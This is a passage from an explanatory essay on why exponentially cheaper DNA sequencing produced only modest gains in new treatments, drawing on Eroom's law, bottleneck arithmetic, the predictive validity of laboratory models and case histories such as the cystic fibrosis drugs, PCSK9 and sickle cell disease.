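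The size of a variant's effect on disease risk made little difference, which helps explain how the disappointing genetic studies of the 2000s could still prove useful. The 101 variants that failed to predict heart disease in Paynter's study each had a small effect on a woman's risk. Such a variant is a poor basis for a diagnosis, but it can still point to a protein that a drug can affect much more strongly than the variant does.

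Other researchers have found the same pattern with different kinds of evidence. *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies* (2024) reports an approval ratio of 2.84 for targets with probably harmful variants in the protein-coding part of the gene. The ratio was only 1.57 for targets supported by evidence that a disease-linked variant also changes the gene's activity or the level of its product. Knowing that a stretch of DNA is linked to a disease is less useful than knowing which gene it affects and how, and cheaper sequencing alone doesn't show which gene is affected or how.

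All these studies are retrospective. They count a drug as having genetic support even if its developers chose the target for other reasons, so they don't measure what happens when a company deliberately picks targets from genetic data. The supported drugs may also differ in other ways. For example, some diseases have simple genetic causes that are easy both to discover and to treat, which would make genetic evidence look more useful than it is. But according to the Mendelian randomization review, the earlier estimates predate the widespread use of better methods for analysing genetic data, so the true benefit could be larger.

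Even if the estimate of 2.6 is correct, the effect on medicine is modest, because most drugs with genetic support would still fail. Minikel and colleagues estimate that a programme entering clinical trials has about a 10 percent chance of approval overall, and *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* puts the share of new drugs in development with genetic support at 15 percent. Together, these figures imply a success rate of about 21 percent with genetic support and 8 percent without it.

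If companies raised the supported share from 15 to 50 percent, the overall success rate would rise from 10 percent to between 14 and 15 percent. King and colleagues cite a similar projection, based on Nelson's original doubling, in which the same change lowers the direct research cost of each launched drug by 22 percent, give or take 13. That would be valuable to an industry that spends billions of dollars per new drug, but companies can make this gain only once, whereas the cost of sequencing halved many times. Genetics could also do more than these studies capture, by revealing targets for diseases that no one yet knows how to treat.

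### How true is "few treatments"?

In 2010 the Discover blogger wrote that drugs and treatments based on genomic research were close to non-existent. This was true of treatments that supply, edit or silence a gene, since regulators had approved none that meets the stricter rule. But targeted cancer drugs were already helping large numbers of patients, so the claim was wrong about all medicine that used knowledge of human genes. The critics' premise holds if they meant treatments that came from sequencing the genome, which Clinton and Collins had promised in 2000.

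The blogger's sentence would be false today on any reasonable count, but "few" still fairly describes what most patients see. Apart from those for cancer and high cholesterol, the new treatments do little for the common diseases that kill most people in rich countries, whereas Clinton had spoken of revolutionising the treatment of most diseases.

Under the stricter rule, which counts the treatments that depend most directly on a gene's sequence, regulators approved one treatment between 2011 and 2015, 15 between 2016 and 2020, and 19 between 2021 and 2025. Under the broader rule, which includes engineered immune cells, they approved 3, 19 and 37. Between the last two periods, approvals grew by about a quarter under the stricter rule and nearly doubled under the broader one. An advocate of accelerating returns can cite the near doubling, but 12 of the 37 latest approvals were for engineered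 immune cells, and most of those were variations on existing products.

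## Why did cheaper sequencing not bring treatments at the same pace?

Most approved genome-based treatments are for rare diseases. Sequencing has done less for common diseases because many genes contribute to each one, and because finding a gene is an early and fairly cheap step in making a drug. Companies still have to choose candidate drugs using laboratory tests that often predict poorly how patients will respond, and then spend years on trials in which most candidates fail.

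### Many genes, each with a small effect

Faults in one gene are enough to cause some illnesses, such as sickle cell disease. Once researchers have found the gene, they know what a treatment has to correct, but working out how to get the treatment safely into the right cells can take many more years.

Heart disease, type 2 diabetes, depression and most other common illnesses have no such single fault. Hundreds or thousands of variants each change a person's risk slightly, and diet, smoking, infections, age and chance also affect it. When one identical twin has rheumatoid arthritis, the other usually does not, although their DNA is almost the same.

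Suppose 10 percent of people develop a disease, and one variant raises a carrier's risk to 10.5 percent. Out of 200 carriers, 21 will become ill instead of 20. Researchers have to compare the DNA of very large numbers of people to detect such a difference, and cheap DNA reading made this possible. But correcting the variant in all 200 carriers would prevent only one case.

A drug that acts on the same protein can have a much larger effect, but researchers first have to identify the protein. Most variants linked to common diseases lie outside the DNA that codes for proteins. They tend to make a gene, sometimes a distant one, slightly more or less active, often only in certain kinds of cell. Researchers need experiments to find the gene and the kind of cell, and to work out whether a drug should raise or lower the gene's activity.

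Jack Scannell, a former drug-industry analyst who now runs a biotechnology company, writes in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that genetic methods have made it easier to find groups of patients whose illness has the same simple cause, and to build good laboratory models of that illness. He says the methods have been much less useful for common diseases, in which single-gene faults matter less. He thinks this difference explains which patients have benefited.

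Some drugs for common illnesses also act on many proteins at once. In Lubroth's interview *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell called them "magic shotguns" and gave psychiatric drugs as the main example. He said that when he last looked, there was no simple relationship between the receptors these drugs bind to and what they do for patients, and genomics had contributed little. If a treatment works by adjusting a dozen proteins together, a list of disease genes is little help in designing it.

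### Eroom's law

Diseases that involve many genes can't be the whole explanation, because the research cost of each new drug had been rising since 1950, long before anyone could sequence a genome. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Scannell and three colleagues divided the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved by the industry's research spending, adjusted for inflation. The number of drugs per billion dollars halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. They named the pattern Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

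Halving every nine years for 60 years amounts to a hundredfold fall. By 2010, the average new drug cost companies $2.17 billion, including failures, according to Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*. The figure for 1950 would have been around $20 million in the same dollars. In a deliberately ludicrous extrapolation, the blogger extended the curve to 2329, when one drug would cost more than the whole world produces, and called this an "anti-Kurzweilian" conclusion.

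The FDA approved a steady 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010. That is linear progress, which fits Kurzweil's description of medicine before the genome. But his description leaves out that spending had to grow exponentially to keep progress linear.

Meanwhile, the industry's tools improved. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) repeat a list of these improvements from the 2012 paper. The number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make per year rose perhaps 800-fold over the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Working out the shape of a protein took less than a thousandth of the labour it had taken 50 years earlier, and testing a collection of compounds against a protein cost a tenth of what it had in the mid-1990s.

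Scannell's team proposed four causes for the decline, and he said in the interview with Lubroth that this explanation was still broadly right for the period up to 2010.

One obstacle to new drugs has been called the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new pop song would have trouble selling if everyone could hear the Beatles' whole catalogue for free and never tired of it. New drugs face this kind of competition because old ones stay effective after their patents expire and often cost about a tenth as much. In 1994, about a third of American prescriptions were for these generic drugs, and the share is now over 90 percent. A company that wants to sell a new blood-pressure pill has to improve on cheap pills that already work, so companies move to diseases that earlier researchers failed to treat.

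Another cause is the "cautious regulator". The US Congress tightened drug law in 1962 after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Later scandals brought further requirements, which regulators seldom loosened. Scannell would now rename this cause, because he thinks regulators mostly reflect what society expects. Researchers in the 1950s could learn quickly by trying drugs on patients in ways that few people would accept today.

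The third is a tendency to "throw money at it". Drug research paid very well for decades, so companies responded to problems by adding staff and money, and large budgets became a mark of status. The tendency has probably weakened since financial returns began to fall around 2000.

Scannell's team called the last cause the "basic research–brute force" bias. Companies overestimated how much molecular biology and the mass screening of compounds would improve the odds that a molecule is safe and works in people. Success rates in human trials did not improve over fifty years, even though the tools changed completely.

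Only the last of these is about tools like sequencing. The other three would have made drugs more expensive even if every new laboratory method had worked as people hoped. The decline described by Eroom's law might therefore have been steeper without sequencing, but very large gains in several tools at once were not enough to reverse it.

The measure is also crude, because a drug that saves millions of lives and a drug that slightly improves on an old one each count as one approval. Scannell himself warns that an approval today is not equivalent to one in the 1960s, and that the most appealing measure, healthy years of life gained, cannot be calculated with any precision.

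### The decline stopped around 2010

The decline ended at about the point where the original data did. In *Breaking Eroom's Law*, Ringel and colleagues analysed the following decade and found that the cost of a new drug had roughly stabilised (summarised in Pande, Richardson and Conde, 2020, *Journal Club*). Annual approvals have about doubled since 2010. Scannell accepts this result, but points out that Ringel's team also found fewer eligible patients per new drug, partly because companies had turned to rare diseases. The number of people helped per dollar may therefore not rise even when the number of new drugs per dollar does.

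Writers still disagree about whether drugs are getting more expensive to develop. Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has "bumped around flat" since 2010. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an investor's newsletter from 2026, reports that Eroom's law has continued to hold, with the cost of a drug still rising exponentially.

The available numbers fit Scannell's account better. In *Talking About Eroom's Law*, the blogger tlint101 combined FDA approvals up to 2024 with spending figures from the American drug industry's trade association, and found about 0.4 drugs approved per billion dollars between 2012 and 2015, and slightly more afterwards. The figure for 2010 was 0.46, or $2.17 billion per drug. If it had kept halving every nine years, it would have fallen to about 0.16 by 2024.

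This is one blogger's rough calculation, and the trade association surveys only its own members. Small companies outside it do a growing share of early research, so the slight rise may not be real. But actual spending would have to be two and a half times the recorded amount to bring 0.4 down to 0.16.

Cheap sequencing probably did not cause the turn in 2010, because prices began to fall sharply only in 2008 and most drugs approved in the next few years had entered development well before then. But older genetic knowledge may have helped. Scannell and Bosley think approvals rose because modern methods had produced better laboratory models of particular cancers and of rare diseases with simple genetic causes.

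### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Speeding up one step of a process helps only as much as that step was holding the process back. Suppose a step takes a share p of the total time, and someone makes it s times faster. The rest of the process still takes 1 − p of the original time, and the improved step takes p/s. The whole process therefore becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, and use it to work out how much faster a whole program runs when only part of it speeds up.

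Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, one for discovery and nine for everything else, so that p is 0.1. If discovery becomes a million times faster, that year shrinks to about half a minute. The other nine years remain, so the whole process is only 1.11 times as fast as before.

Most of that gain comes early. A tenfold speedup in discovery makes the whole process 1.10 times as fast, and the remaining hundred-thousandfold improvement adds only about 1 percent. An exponential fall in the price of a tool can therefore have little effect on the final product, because after the first few halvings the tool accounts for almost none of the total and later halvings save almost nothing.

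The 10 percent is an illustration, and discovery often takes a larger share of the time. If it took 40 percent, instant discovery would make the whole process 1.67 times as fast. That would be a large benefit to patients, but it is far from a millionfold speedup. Reading DNA is also only one part of discovery.

The same formula applies to cost. The Century of Biology cites a 2024 report for the US Department of Health and Human Services, which estimated that work before human trials accounts for 7 percent of the direct cost of developing a drug. The three phases of human trials account for about 68 percent, and most of the rest goes on studies after approval. If all the work before trials were free, the direct cost would fall by 7 percent.

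The newsletter's author, who invests in young biotechnology companies, objects that this understates the value of better discovery. Small companies usually sell a drug or find a partner before the expensive final trials. Early work makes up about 30 percent of their costs through the end of phase 2, so even for them, free discovery would save no more than that unless it also produced better drugs.

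That last condition matters a great deal because companies have to pay for their failures. Suppose discovery costs $10 million per candidate, trials cost an average of $90 million per candidate, and nine out of ten candidates fail. A company then spends $1 billion on ten candidates to get one approved drug, and $900 million of that goes to the nine that fail.

| Change | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|
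| None | $1 billion |
| Discovery becomes a million times cheaper | $900 million |
| Trials become half as expensive | $550 million |
| Two in ten candidates succeed instead of one | $500 million |

Making discovery almost free reduces the cost by the same factor of 1.11 as before, while doubling the success rate saves five times as much. The example is simplified, since a candidate that fails in phase 1 costs far less than one that fails in phase 3, but spending on failures does make up most of the real cost of developing drugs.

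The example also shows that genetics can help much more than one would expect from the price of sequencing. At the estimated success rates, an approved drug would cost about $480 million with genetic support (21 percent) and $1.25 billion without it (8 percent). The benefit comes from knowing more about the target. Once researchers have that knowledge, it makes no difference to the trials whether reading the DNA cost $1,000 or $60.

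Amdahl's formula assumes that improving one step leaves the others unchanged. But if faster discovery produced candidates that failed less often, trials would also yield more drugs for the same money. The industry expected its new tools to do this, but they mostly didn't. The explanation involves how companies decide which candidates to test in people.

### Predictive validity

Before a drug enters human trials, researchers test it in a laboratory model of the disease, such as a protein in a dish, a cell culture, a mouse with a similar illness or a computer simulation. A model's predictive validity is how well its results predict what drugs do in patients. About 90 percent of projects fail in people, Scannell told Lubroth, although presumably nearly all of them had already worked in cells and mice.

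Scannell and Bosley studied how much the quality of these models matters compared with the number of candidates researchers test. Their mathematical model gives every candidate one score for how it does in the laboratory and another for how it would do in patients. Both scores follow a bell curve. A correlation coefficient measures how closely they agree, from 0, where the laboratory score carries no information about the patient score, to 1, where it predicts the patient score exactly.

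A candidate counts as a good drug if its patient score is above a threshold that few candidates reach. The company can't see that score in advance, so it sends a candidate to trials if its laboratory score is above another threshold. Testing more candidates lets the company be choosier. With a million candidates instead of 10,000, for example, it can take the best one in a million. The model then calculates what share of the chosen candidates are good drugs.

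When one candidate in 100 would work in patients, their equations give these shares:

| Correlation with patient outcomes | Best 1 in 10,000 chosen | Best 1 in 100,000 chosen | Best 1 in 1,000,000 chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | 5.9% | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 46% | 57% |

If the correlation is 0.4, a company that picks the top-scoring candidate out of 10,000 will be right 21 percent of the time. Screening ten times as many candidates raises this to 28 percent. Improving the correlation to 0.5 instead raises it from 21 to 35 percent, which would otherwise take a hundred times as much screening. If the correlation is only 0.1, even screening a hundred times as many candidates makes almost no difference.

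Screening more candidates helps so little because the top laboratory score rises slowly as the number screened grows. The cutoff for the best one in 10,000 is 3.7 standard deviations above the average laboratory score, and for the best one in a million it is only 4.8. A candidate's expected patient score is its laboratory score multiplied by the correlation between the two. Screening a hundred times as many candidates therefore raises the expected patient score by about a quarter, the same gain as raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5.

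Several mediocre tests in a row are a poor substitute for one good test. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of all candidates would work in patients, and a tenth pass each test. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good drug for every 14 candidates. Three tests with correlations of 0.6 need 70 candidates to find one, and more of the candidates they select are bad.

The result depends on some assumptions. Scannell and Bosley often, but not always, got similar results when they replaced the bell curve with other distributions. Screening matters more when good drugs are extremely rare and the laboratory model is already very good. Nobody knows the true correlation for most laboratory models, because measuring it would require giving patients many drugs, including those that failed in the laboratory. The calculation therefore shows how much a small difference in quality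 could matter, but not how good the industry's models are.

Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that a decline in the quality of laboratory models explains Eroom's law. Once a good model has led to good drugs, researchers no longer need it. Tests on animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure predicted patients' responses well, so researchers found effective drugs, which are now cheap generics. Companies moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, for which the models are poor. Even a slight fall in the average quality of the remaining models could cancel out enormous gains in screening speed.

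This gives some content to the usual explanation that drug companies had already picked the low-hanging fruit. Scannell and Bosley object that people who say this rarely explain what the fruit is, and often judge how hard it was to reach by how much the research cost, which makes the explanation circular. They define the fruit as diseases with good laboratory models. Their explanation doesn't require good compounds or targets to be running out, and Scannell sees no sign that they are. Economists find that research is getting more expensive in other fields too, but the cause there may be different.

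Early drug researchers sometimes did without a laboratory model. According to Drug Target Review, every major class of antidepressant came from giving compounds to people and watching what happened. Tests on people are an excellent guide to how a drug will affect other people, but running them with so little preparation was dangerous.

Genomics encouraged companies to rely more on tests of isolated proteins and less on tests of living tissue. In the 1960s, the pharmacologist James Black developed beta-blockers, which treat heart disease, by testing compounds on living heart tissue. Researchers then inferred that a receptor existed from how tissues responded to drugs, so they already knew that drugs could act on it. By the 1990s, a drug target usually meant the protein made by a particular gene. Companies could test huge numbers of compounds against the isolated protein, which was faster and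 more convenient than using heart tissue. But a compound that binds tightly to a protein in a dish may do nothing useful in the body, or may harm it.

Sequencing gives companies many more targets to screen, but that helps little if their disease models are poor. In a single-gene disease, sequencing can also improve the model, because cells that carry a patient's own genetic fault are likely to resemble the real disease.

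Better models are valuable, but a company that invests in them can't easily keep the benefit. Once it publishes early results in patients, competitors learn which target works and can make their own drugs against it without paying for the model. A new compound, by contrast, has strong patent protection. By 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials. According to Scannell, nearly everyone involved considered the models used to choose them inadequate.

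The calculation suggests that AI could save a great deal by predicting patients' responses better, but would save little by proposing more compounds to test in a poor model. How much AI can do about any of this is a separate question.

### The Grove fallacy

Some people in the computer industry thought the drug industry was badly run. The best known was Andy Grove, who had led the chipmaker Intel and had Parkinson's disease. In 2007 he complained about the "lack of real output" from drug companies. He contrasted progress in computer chips with progress in treating Parkinson's, which still relied on L-dopa, a drug from the 1960s. Freethought Blogs' *Why was Andrew Grove speaking at the Society for Neuroscience?* (2007) discusses his remarks. Star Chamber's *Grove* (2007) mocked him for wanting tougher managers and weaker regulators.

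Grove also thought drug companies should learn from their failures as Intel did, according to Begley in *Andy Grove where are the cures*. When Intel opened a new production line, many of the first chips were faulty, and engineers studied them instead of throwing them away. The advice is sensible but harder to follow in medicine. An engineer can take a faulty chip apart and compare it with the design. When a drug fails in a trial, researchers often learn only that patients did not improve, and can't tell whether they had the wrong target, dose or patients.

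Derek Lowe, a drug chemist who writes the blog *In the Pipeline*, replied that medical research is harder than making chips, partly because people did not build the human body. Chip designers understand their product because they made it, while biologists study extremely complex and strange systems produced by billions of years of evolution. Judging drug research by the pace of chip development later became known as the Grove fallacy.

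Freethought Blogs added that Intel never had to repair its old products. It replaced each chip with a better one, and nobody expected it to turn a 1980s processor into a modern one. Doctors have to treat the patient they have, while the patient's body keeps running.

Vijay Pande, a Stanford professor and venture capitalist, defended something close to Grove's view in *How to Engineer Biology* (2018). He agreed that biology is complex and easy to break, and that its complexity causes many drug failures. But he argued that people can engineer things they do not fully understand, as they have long done with materials. He wrote that expensive drugs often fail, while expensive bridges rarely do, because people currently discover drugs instead of designing them as they design bridges. He wanted biologists to combine standard parts, automate experiments so that others could repeat them, measure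 progress and improve their methods in small steps.

His best example is immune cells engineered to attack cancer. Scientists join a piece of protein that recognises a cancer cell to another that activates the immune cell. The treatment works, and it shows that people can design some functions that nature never produced. But most of the approved products target one of two proteins on blood or lymph cells. If protein pieces could be combined as easily to treat other cancers, companies would probably have many more such treatments by now.

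Pande's argument from compounding is weaker. He wrote that chips, data storage and genomics became 1,000 times cheaper in a decade through yearly improvements of only 30 percent. But a 30 percent gain each year compounds to about 14-fold in ten years. Even if he meant costs fell by 30 percent each year, the total would be about 35-fold. A thousandfold improvement in a decade requires doubling every year, so modest steps that any laboratory could copy would not produce it.

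Pande also asked why the rest of biology can't follow genomics, where by his count costs had fallen more than a million-fold in two decades. Sequencing is unusually well suited to this kind of progress because engineers can test a new machine on a sample whose sequence they already know, and learn within days whether it reads DNA correctly. To find out whether a drug slows Alzheimer's disease, researchers may have to follow hundreds of patients for more than a year. Pande's methods could make each laboratory step cheaper and more reliable, but a test that measures the wrong thing would still be a poor guide to how a drug affects patients.

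Several people who worked in the field, including Lowe, answered Pande within days. *No, the Groves Fallacy Can't be Retired Yet* (2018), on the blog Omics! Omics!, judged Pande mostly wrong despite his experience in experimental biology. In a second post, *Failure* (2018), the same blogger conceded that billion-dollar drugs fail far more often than billion-dollar bridges, but thought engineers owed much of their success to earlier failures. On that view, Grove was right that engineers learn from failures, and the problem with drugs is that each lesson takes years and costs so much.

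Davies (2019), in *Real-World Synthetic Biology*, examined how developers had made products in synthetic biology, the field that most openly models itself on engineering. Few projects on or near the market had used standard parts or designs based on predictive models, and their developers had relied heavily on trial and error. This suggests that biological engineering was at an early stage, even in organisms much simpler than a human patient, though it doesn't refute Pande's claim that biology can become an engineering discipline.

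Pande attributes Moore's law to human determination, since no law of physics required chips to improve. He is right that engineers and investors had to work for it. The drug industry also worked hard, yet by 2010 it was spending about a hundred times as much on each new drug as it had in 1950.

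## Was ten years too short a time to judge?

The advocates' first answer was that the critics of 2010 had judged too early. Aaron Saenz made this argument that July on Singularity Hub, a website sympathetic to Kurzweil's forecasts. He pointed out that thirty doublings turn one into about a billion, but the early doublings disappear "in the noise". After ten doublings the total is about a thousand, a millionth of its final size, so someone who measured it then might well conclude that nothing was happening.

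The arithmetic is right, but the early stages of doubling look much the same as no growth at all. To use this reply, an advocate needs separate evidence that treatments are doubling. Cheaper sequencing can't provide it, because the cost of sequencing had already halved about 17 times by 2010, and that change was easy to see.

### The genome project at half time

Kurzweil supports the reply with the history of the Human Genome Project. Halfway through its fifteen-year schedule, he says, scientists had sequenced only 1 percent of the genome, and sceptics thought the project was failing. But output was doubling every year, and 1 percent is seven doublings from 100 percent, so seven more years were enough to finish.

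The real history was less smooth. The project began in 1990, and Human Genome News' *New Five-Year Plan in Process as HGP Passes Midpoint* (1998) announced in July 1998 that it had reached the middle of its schedule that year. By October, scientists had finished about 6 percent of the sequence. In *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*, Russo reports that Bob Waterston, who ran one of the largest sequencing centres, later put the 1998 figure at 10 percent. He may have included rougher data. Kurzweil's 1 percent is close to what a smooth curve would give, since one ten-thousandth of the genome in 1990, doubled seven times, makes 1.3 percent. From 6 percent, the project needed about four more doublings to finish, instead of the seven it would have needed from 1 percent.

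His annual doubling is a fair average for the years that followed. The finished share rose to about 20 percent by May 2000, according to the Sanger Institute's *Public consortium launches final phase of human genome sequencing* (2000). Collins, Morgan and Patrinos reported in *The Human Genome Project* that scientists had finished about 98 percent of the part that contains genes by April 2003. These figures imply that the finished share doubled every 11 months at first and about every 15 months after that, so a straight-line forecast made in 1998 would have been badly wrong.

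But the planners of the Human Genome Project had not expected sequencing to proceed at a steady rate. In *Contemplating the End of the Beginning* (2001), Collins explains that they deliberately started with maps of the genome, better machines and the smaller genomes of simpler organisms. Pilot sequencing of human DNA began only in the mid-1990s. The small share sequenced by 1998 was therefore a poor measure of how the project was going, and researchers told Human Genome News they still expected to finish on time and within budget.

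The project then sped up because its managers decided to finish a draft sooner. In February 1999, with less than 15 percent of the genome sequenced, Collins proposed to have a rough draft of 90 percent by the spring of 2000, 18 months ahead of schedule. He estimated that the five largest centres could make up to 36 million readings a year, each 500 letters long, and that three-quarters would succeed. That would produce 13.5 billion letters, enough to cover the genome four and a half times, which was about what a draft required. Some centres had to increase their output tenfold within months, although experience suggested that attempts to more than triple output in a year nearly always failed. They completed the draft in June 2000 with new machines, much more funding and a lower standard of accuracy. Waterston also credited competition from Celera, but Collins thought most of the advances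 would have happened without it.

Sequencing of the last part of the genome did not follow the curve of yearly doubling. The 2003 sequence left out about 8 percent of the genome, mostly long repetitive regions that the machines of the time could not piece together. If output had kept doubling every year, scientists would have needed about six weeks to add the missing part. *The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk, Koren and colleagues, 2022) supplied it 19 years after the 2003 sequence.

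### Are treatments doubling?

Kurzweil's method worked for the genome because everyone knew how many letters there were, each letter counted the same, and the number of letters read kept doubling. It is much harder to apply to treatments. Regulatory approvals are easy to count, but each counts as one regardless of how many patients the treatment helps.

Nobody knows how many treatments would be needed in total, either. The closest thing to a known total is the list of several thousand single-gene diseases, and no such list exists for heart disease or depression. If the single-gene list had 5,000 entries, the twenty or so diseases that the 37 gene and RNA treatments cover would be 0.4 percent of it, and that number would have to double eight times to cover the whole list.

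The number of these treatments rose from one at the end of 2015 to 16 five years later and 35 by the end of 2025. This growth looks explosive because a running total that starts near zero always multiplies quickly at first. If regulators had approved exactly 15 treatments in each five-year period, with no acceleration, the total would have gone from one to 16 to 31, which is nearly the same.

Comparing approvals in each period is more informative. They rose from 15 to 19. At that rate they would double about every 15 years, though with numbers this small the whole increase could be due to chance.

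*The clinical trials puzzle*, however, reports a decline earlier in the process, from about 99 new drugs entering human trials each year in the early 2000s to about 33 a year between 2011 and 2020. Of the 339 new drugs in that later decade, only 88 acted on a protein that no earlier drug had targeted. The decline may be partly an artefact of the data, because approvals in the United States rose over the same decade. Still, these figures don't support the idea that the number of treatments was doubling unnoticed.

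### How long discoveries usually take

An advocate can make a more modest reply that does not depend on doubling and has much better evidence. Medical discoveries usually take decades to reach patients, so ten years would have been too short to judge any of them.

In 2008, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues traced the history of 32 drugs and other interventions for which at least one study claiming a benefit had received 1,000 citations. Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* quotes their results at length. In *Timelines of translational science* (2017), McNamee, Walsh and Ledley examined drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2014, and compared their results with earlier ones from Cockburn and Henderson and from Eder and colleagues.

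| Study | Sample | Start of the lag | End of the lag | Typical lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues | 32 highly cited interventions | First paper or patent on the substance | First highly cited claim of benefit | 24 years (median) |
| Cockburn and Henderson | 21 important drugs, 1965–1992 | Key enabling discovery | Market launch | 25 years (average) |
| Eder and colleagues | Drugs that were the first of their kind, 1999–2013 | Paper identifying the target or an early compound | FDA approval | 22 years (median) |
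| McNamee and colleagues | 102 drugs, 2010–2014 | Research on the target takes off | FDA approval | 36 years (median) |

The first three agree partly by luck, because they timed different things. In the 2008 study, the middle half of the lags ran from 14 to 44 years. The median was 17 years for claims that later research did not contradict and 44 for those it contradicted or weakened, many of which concerned old substances such as vitamin E. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008) also objected that counting citations favours treatments for common or prominent diseases. The sample contained no cancer antibodies or gene tests, which are among the things genomics was supposed to deliver.

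McNamee and colleagues got a longer lag mainly because they started counting earlier. Where their sample overlapped with Eder's, their starting points came 12 years before his on average, which accounts for most of the difference between 22 and 36 years. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such lags and found few that they could compare. Still, ten years is short by any of these measures, so none of this supports the critics' case.

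### When is a target ready?

McNamee's team, based at Bentley University in Massachusetts, also asked how mature the research on a target has to be before it leads to a drug. They measured maturity by counting scientific papers. If N is the number of papers on a target so far, and L the number it will eventually approach, their model is

log N = log L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))).

Here t is the year, t₀ is the midpoint of the growth period and r sets how fast the field develops. Research takes off 1.32/r years before the midpoint, where the curve bends upward most sharply, and becomes established 1.32/r years after it, where the curve bends downward most sharply. For a target that will eventually have 10,000 papers, research takes off at about seven papers and becomes established at about 1,400.

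The median target took 25 years to get from one point to the other. None of the 102 drugs won approval before research on its target was established. The 73 that entered human trials after that point spent an average of 8.5 years in clinical development, compared with 11.5 years for those that entered trials earlier.

Suppose research on some gene took off when the draft genome appeared in 2000. On the median timetable, the research would become established in 2025, and a drug based on it would enter human trials around 2028 and be approved in 2036. The critics wrote when such research was less than halfway to becoming established.

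These figures cover only drugs that succeeded, and the team warned that maturity may not have caused their success. Promising trial results also lead people to write more papers, so the drugs' success could have contributed to the maturity. But later events seem to support the same group's work on gene therapy. *Why commercialization of gene therapy stalled* reported in 2013 that the field had been growing since the 1980s but was only just approaching the maturity that products seem to need. Investors had put most of their money into methods that were still immature. Regulators approved nearly all of today's gene therapies for inherited disorders after the paper appeared.

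For most discoveries, however, more time doesn't help. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and her colleagues had earlier followed 101 claims of a promising clinical use, published in leading journals between 1979 and 1983. By 2003, five had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors used only one of those widely. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* adds that if a technology had no published human study after 10 to 12 years, it was unlikely ever to get one. This is compatible with the much longer wait for trials that McNamee's team found, because research on a target usually begins long before anyone publishes a paper describing a promising treatment.

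The process does not start until someone studies the gene, even if its sequence is known. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* reports that researchers still concentrate on genes that were already popular before 2003. An American government programme identified promising targets for Alzheimer's disease, and 44 percent of those genes had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease. The 36 years may not have begun for genes like these.

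### Cystic fibrosis, PCSK9 and sickle cell disease

In 1989, a team led by Lap-Chee Tsui and Francis Collins found the gene for cystic fibrosis, a disease that clogs the lungs with thick mucus. The gene carries the instructions for a protein channel that lets chloride pass through the cell's surface. Almost 90 percent of patients share an error in the gene that makes cells destroy the protein before it reaches the surface (Lasker Foundation, 2025).

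Scientists first hoped to supply a working gene, but ten years later that effort was struggling. In 1992, Michael Welsh had shown that the faulty protein could reach the cell surface and work a little if he cooled the cells, so a drug might rescue it. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation paid a small company to look for one, and the company's scientists screened more than a million compounds in two years.

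American regulators approved the first drug, ivacaftor, in 2012. According to *Welsh, González, and Negulescu share Lasker Award recognizing transformative treatments* (Singer and Budinger, 2025), it suited only about one patient in 20. Trikafta, which combines three drugs and works against the most common error, followed in 2019. More than 90 percent of American patients can now take a drug of this kind, and those who start young can expect a nearly normal lifespan.

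The first drug therefore came 23 years after the discovery, and one that helps most patients came after 30. McNamee and colleagues date the take-off of research on the protein to 1976, which makes the lag to the first drug 36 years, equal to their median. Twenty years after the discovery, no drug had been approved, but a critic would have been wrong to give up. Cheaper sequencing would have saved little of that time, though, because researchers had the gene from the start. They spent the years learning what its protein did and finding molecules that repaired it.

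The PCSK9 gene led to drugs much faster. In 2003, researchers in Paris and Montreal found that some families with dangerously high cholesterol carry overactive versions of it. Its protein causes liver cells to destroy the receptors that remove LDL, the harmful form of cholesterol, from the blood. Jonathan Cohen and Helen Hobbs in Dallas then found that people with broken copies of the gene had low LDL, much less heart disease and no obvious ill effects, which suggested that a drug blocking the protein might prevent heart disease safely.

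Regulators approved two antibodies against the protein in 2015, only 12 years after the discovery. Companies already knew how to make antibodies, and a blood test shows within weeks whether LDL has fallen. Among the genes that researchers tied to disease after the draft genome, PCSK9 is probably the best example of one that soon led to drugs for a common condition. Those drugs were just entering human trials in 2010.

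The lag for sickle cell disease depends almost entirely on when one starts counting. In 1949, Linus Pauling and colleagues traced the disease to abnormal haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Regulators approved Casgevy, the gene-editing treatment, 74 years later. But Casgevy works by disabling a switch that blood-forming cells need to use a different gene, BCL11A, which normally turns off the haemoglobin that babies make before birth. Patients then make this fetal haemoglobin again, which keeps their blood cells from deforming even though their faulty haemoglobin gene is unchanged.

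Researchers linked BCL11A to fetal haemoglobin in 2007 and 2008, using the same kind of genetic survey that had predicted heart disease so badly. In 2012, Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed how to use CRISPR to cut DNA. The lag was about 15 years from the first discovery and 11 from the second. The critics wrote two years after the BCL11A discovery and before the CRISPR one.

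All three cases are successes, and choosing examples with hindsight makes patience look wise. When Richard Lifton presented the Lasker award for the cystic fibrosis drugs, he noted that researchers had found the mutations behind thousands of genetic diseases, but that treating those diseases remained a major challenge.

### Why the COVID-19 vaccines came so quickly

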